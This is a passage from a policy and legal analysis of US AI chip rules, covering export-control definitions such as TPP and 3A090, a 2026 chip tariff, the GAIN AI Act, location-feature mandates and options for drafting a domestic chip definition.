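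BIS could get a location feature into some chips sold in the United States by making it a condition of export licenses. NVIDIA might then build the feature into every chip, including those it sells domestically. A vendor that never applies for a license would not face that condition.

A general duty at home therefore needs another law. Congress's power over interstate commerce, which underlies the federal rules on seat belts in new cars, should be broad enough to support such a law. Presidents have also used older statutes for narrower purposes. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which relied partly on the Defense Production Act, created reporting duties for large computing clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second. This threshold applied to the cluster rather than the chip and did not use TPP. President Trump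 revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who escapes an export-triggered mandate

A chip startup that sells only to American customers has no exports to license, and it may never determine its chip's ECCN because the EAR do not require classification for domestic sales. Its chip could be faster than an H100 and still fall outside a mandate that applies only to exports, reexports and foreign transfers.

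| Transaction | Would an export-triggered mandate apply? |
|---|---|
| A vendor sells chips from an Arizona plant to a data center in Ohio | No |
| A packaging company in Taiwan ships finished chips straight to the United States | Probably not, because a reexport goes to another *foreign* country |
| The packaging company first hands the chips to a board maker in Taiwan | Arguably, if the handover counts as an in-country transfer |
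| A cloud company installs chips of its own design in its Iowa data center | No, once the chips are in the country |
| The Ohio data center later sells its used chips to a buyer in Brazil | Yes, but the exporter is now the data center |

In the last case, the data center would have to show that its chips have a working security mechanism. If the vendor did not build one in, the data center could not add the circuits later and would have to depend on audits or software.

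Smugglers can exploit the same gap. A front company can buy chips in the United States and secretly ship them abroad. The mandate then legally applies to the front company as an exporter, but the company will ignore it. The vendor could have built in the feature but didn't have to, because its sale was domestic. The strongest security reason to cover domestic sales is that the feature would already be in the chip when the front company bought it.

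### The January 2026 tariff

BIS's measures have already entered domestic law through the tariff schedule. On January 14, 2026, President Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law on imports that threaten national security. Its text, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), covers a chip, or a product containing one, that falls in either of these ranges:

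- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with total DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with total DRAM bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

The proclamation copies BIS's formula for TPP, including the rules on bit length and dense rates, but does not use performance density. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's summary, traces the parameters to US export control rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), a fact sheet, gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The proclamation's ranges fit those two chips closely and exclude most others.

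| Product | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200, main version | 15,832 | 4,800 | In the lower range |
| NVIDIA H200 NVL, expansion card | about 13,360 | 4,800 | Outside, TPP too low |
| NVIDIA H100, main version | 15,832 | 3,350 | Outside, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | In the upper range |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Outside, memory too slow |
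| NVIDIA B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | Outside, too fast on both measures |

NVIDIA lists 8-bit rates with sparsity of 3,958 teraflops for the main version of the H200 and 3,341 for the NVL. On these numbers, the NVL falls outside the range by about 5 percent. The drafters may have had only the main version in mind, since the fact sheet does not distinguish the two.

The tariff makes more sense as a charge on sales to China than as a measure against dangerous chips, because it spares the B300 and taxes the slower H200. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* pointed out that both named chips had just been cleared for the Chinese market. Under BIS's January rule, that clearance depends on shipping from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer enters the United States first and incurs the duty. The proclamation also rules out drawback,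 the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips on import.

Most domestic uses are exempt from the tariff. The proclamation lists US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add others. But it defines a US data center as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. An established company that adds 20 megawatts of AI servers for its own business could qualify for no exemption and pay the tariff, while a much larger competitor pays no tariff.

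The exemption for data centers may not last. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the Commerce Department had not published the review due on July 1. In October, *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, described the exemption as still under review. CCIA, which has an interest in a high figure, estimated that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers for data centers would cost the country about $180 billion a year in investment and output.

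The tariff is a precedent for using BIS's formula in a governance mandate, but not its thresholds. The White House kept BIS's method of calculating TPP and set new thresholds for a different purpose.

### The GAIN AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would use a chip definition to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Senator Banks introduced it in November 2025 with Warren, Cotton and three other senators. Six months later he reused its tests for TPP, performance density and bandwidth in the AI OVERWATCH Act, so the GAIN AI Act would also cover the H20. Like that bill, it excludes products outside data centers, but it does not exclude CPUs, so it could cover a server CPU with very fast memory.

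If NVIDIA wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to a company in China, it would have to announce the offer publicly, give American buyers at least 15 business days to respond, and give preference to any that wanted some or all of the chips. It would also have to certify in its license application that it had no backlog of American orders, expected none in the next 12 months as a result of the sale, and was not offering the Chinese company better terms. BIS would have to refuse the license without that certification. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected that these conditions would hurt the global market for American chips.

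The duty benefits customers in the United States, but it begins with an export license, so a vendor that sells only domestically has no duty to its customers under the bill. The certification rules also do not apply to a product that a company designs and makes exclusively for internal use.

One provision, however, would make TPP matter for chips in American data centers. Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill exempts "trusted" American companies from some license requirements if most of their computing power is in the United States, measured by the total TPP of their covered chips. A cloud company with 60,000 H100s in the United States and 20,000 B300s abroad would have three quarters of its chips at home but less than half of its TPP, about 950 million against 1.12 billion abroad. It would fail the test, and it could find that out only by calculating the TPP of its domestic chips.

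The thresholds changed as the proposal developed. A version that senators offered for the annual defense bill in September 2025 stated a policy of denying export licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or above (U.S. Congress, 2025). In that proposal, a TPP of 2,400 alone made a chip "advanced", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. By November, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 also needed a density of 1.6 to qualify. The Senate's defense bill included a version of the GAIN AI Act, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

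### The case for reusing the definition

TPP already solves a problem that a new domestic measure would have to solve again. Executive Order 14110 counted operations per second without adjusting for the length of the numbers. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits but about 101,000 at 16 bits, so a company with 70,000 H100s could be above or below the threshold depending on the format it counted. TPP gives the same result for both formats. BIS has also spent four years answering questions about the details of TPP.

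Most large vendors also have staff who calculate TPP and performance density for each new product. Even a startup that sells only domestically has often done the calculation, because its foundry may need the figures to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a.

A shared definition would also let vendors keep one product line. NVIDIA sells the same H100 in Ohio and in Germany. If Congress required a location feature only on exported chips, NVIDIA would probably include it on domestic ones too, since a separate version would cost more to design, test and stock. A domestic requirement covering the same chips would then add little burden for NVIDIA and mainly affect vendors that do not export. If the domestic definition differed, some chips would need the feature in only one market, and every vendor would have to check its chips against both definitions.

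### The case against

BIS chose the thresholds to limit what a foreign rival can buy. Whether they suit a domestic mandate depends on the mandate's purpose.

Export definitions work well for a domestic mandate meant to prevent smuggling. A chip bought in Ohio and shipped secretly to China is as useful to the buyer as one exported directly, so the same chips matter in both cases. The definitions work much less well if Congress is worried about someone training a dangerous model inside the United States. One H100 at a university poses little risk of that, and 100,000 in one building might pose a serious one, but 3A090 classifies each chip identically. A cluster threshold like the one in the 2023 executive order addresses that concern more directly.

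Aarne and Petrie leave open which chips count as AI-relevant for this reason. They write that the choice depends on the policy goal, the state of technology and the assessment of risk, and that a requirement could also depend on the chip's intended user or use. They expect that governance can concentrate on data centers, because they doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers.

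Another difficulty is that export definitions can change without the usual rulemaking procedure. When an agency regulates domestic products, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal, consider comments and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these steps, and BIS also relies on a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs. Its February 2025 correction to 3A090 took effect on February 11, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

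The remote access rule of November 2026 took effect almost as quickly, only three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster. Other parts of the government may also decide what BIS publishes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

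Speed and secrecy have a purpose in export control, because advance notice lets foreign buyers stockpile chips. That reason is much weaker for a rule about what an American vendor must build into chips for American customers. If the domestic rule followed 3A090, a trade negotiation with China could change an Ohio startup's product requirements within days.

### Testing the thresholds on consumer cards

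A fixed threshold should cover more ordinary products as chips improve. The table can be used to check this for two lines of NVIDIA gaming cards: the fastest card of each generation and a card costing roughly $500 to $600. The TPP values come from NVIDIA's published specifications. The fifth column treats each card as a data center product, and the last column applies Note 2.

| Card and year | Launch price | TPP | Density | Tier if sold for data centers | Tier as a gaming card |
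|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | $1,199 | about 1,820 | 2.4 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | $1,499 | about 2,270 | 3.6 | 3A090.b | Outside |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| RTX 2070 (2018) | $599 | about 1,010 | 2.3 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 3070 (2020) | $499 | about 1,300 | 3.3 | Outside | Outside |
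| RTX 4070 (2023) | $599 | 1,864 | 6.3 | 3A090.a | Outside |
| RTX 5070 (2025) | $549 | 1,976 | 7.5 | 3A090.a | Outside |

The objection is right about the lower thresholds. In 2020 a mid-range card missed them even when judged as a data center chip, but by 2023 its successor met the higher tier's thresholds. A domestic mandate that copied the thresholds but omitted the market exclusion would require a location feature in a $549 graphics card.

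So far, the objection is much weaker with Note 2 in place. Only the top card in each of the last two generations has a TPP above 4,800. The mid-range card's TPP took more than six years to double, and at that pace it would not reach 4,800 until about 2033. But TPP can rise much faster. AMD's $499 RX 7800 XT had a TPP of about 1,190 in 2023, and its $599 RX 9070 XT had about 3,100 in 2025. NVIDIA's $999 RTX 5080 has about 3,600, so an increase of a third would take its successor past the limit.

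Ordinary laptops fall far below all of these thresholds. Microsoft's Copilot+ label requires an AI processor that performs 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320.

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs altogether if they stop any single buyer from stockpiling them. They suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. This would be cheaper than putting a hardware feature in every card, and it would directly check for bulk purchases, which a chip definition doesn't cover.

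### Four ways to write a domestic definition

A law could prohibit anyone, starting in 2029, from selling a covered data center chip in the United States, or putting one of their own into service there, unless the chip has a working location feature. Covering service as well as sales matters because a company that designs chips for its own data centers never sells them.

Suppose a startup makes an accelerator with a TPP of 6,000 and a performance density of 10, and sells it only to American cloud companies. After a trade agreement with China, BIS raises the 4,800 threshold to 10,000 and deletes the lower ones. Whether the mandate still covers the startup depends on how Congress wrote the definition.

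| Definition in the law | Who can change coverage | How fast | Effect on the startup when BIS loosens 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090 "as amended" | BIS | Days | The duty ends at once |
| 3A090 as of January 1, 2027 | Congress | Usually years | None |
| Numbers and formulas in the statute | Congress | Usually years | None |
| Chips that an agency designates | The agency, by rule | Months to more than a year | None until the agency acts |

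Citing 3A090 as amended keeps the domestic and export rules aligned without further action by Congress. It also means that officials setting export policy would change a domestic product rule whenever they amended the entry. Vendors could easily adapt if BIS loosened the entry, but if BIS tightened it, a chip already in production could become illegal to sell before its vendor had time to redesign it.

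Drafters who cite 3A090 should add "as amended", because a bare reference would leave vendors unsure which version applies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a specific provision normally adopts the provision as it stood when Congress passed the law, while a reference to a general body of law follows later changes. The Court was discussing references to statutes, and a court might treat a reference to an export entry differently.

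**Freezing 3A090 as of a set date** removes that uncertainty because BIS could no longer change the domestic duty. But BIS also couldn't correct mistakes in it, such as the unclear treatment of configurable logic in an FPGA, and vendors would have to keep consulting the old text after BIS had replaced it.

**Copying the numbers into the statute** has much the same effect and makes the law readable by itself, provided Congress also copies the formulas and technical notes. The GAIN AI Act lists the thresholds but takes the definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 without giving a date. If courts read that reference as including later changes, BIS could alter the bill's coverage without changing a threshold. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,000 and a density of 4 does not meet the bill's numerical thresholds. If BIS began to count sparse rates, the same chip could have a TPP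 of 2,000 and a density of 8, which would meet them. The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids this by freezing the formulas. The tariff proclamation includes the full TPP formula, but a president can replace the proclamation.

A domestic statute whose chip definition BIS cannot change could also have the odd effect of regulating domestic sales more strictly than exports. The Chip Security Act depends on 3A090, so after BIS loosened the entry, the startup could probably export its accelerator without a location feature but would still have to build one into every unit it sold in the United States.

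**Letting an agency designate chips** is the most flexible choice, because the agency could add a product like the H20 without waiting for a general threshold to cover it. It also gives vendors the least certainty and encourages each to lobby for its own product. Congress can limit this power. The GAIN AI Act, for example, would let the head of BIS add technical parameters only after 36 months and after public notice and comment. It provides no power to remove any, so narrowing its coverage would require a new law.

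For a feature that vendors must design into hardware, the most workable arrangement is probably to put the numbers and formulas in the statute and let an agency tighten or loosen them after public comment. Changes that exempt chips could take effect immediately. Changes that cover more chips should apply only to those that reach the market perhaps two years later, so that a small vendor has time to complete another design. When BIS changes 3A090, the statute could require the agency to review the domestic numbers within a fixed period and explain whether the reason for the export change also applies domestically.
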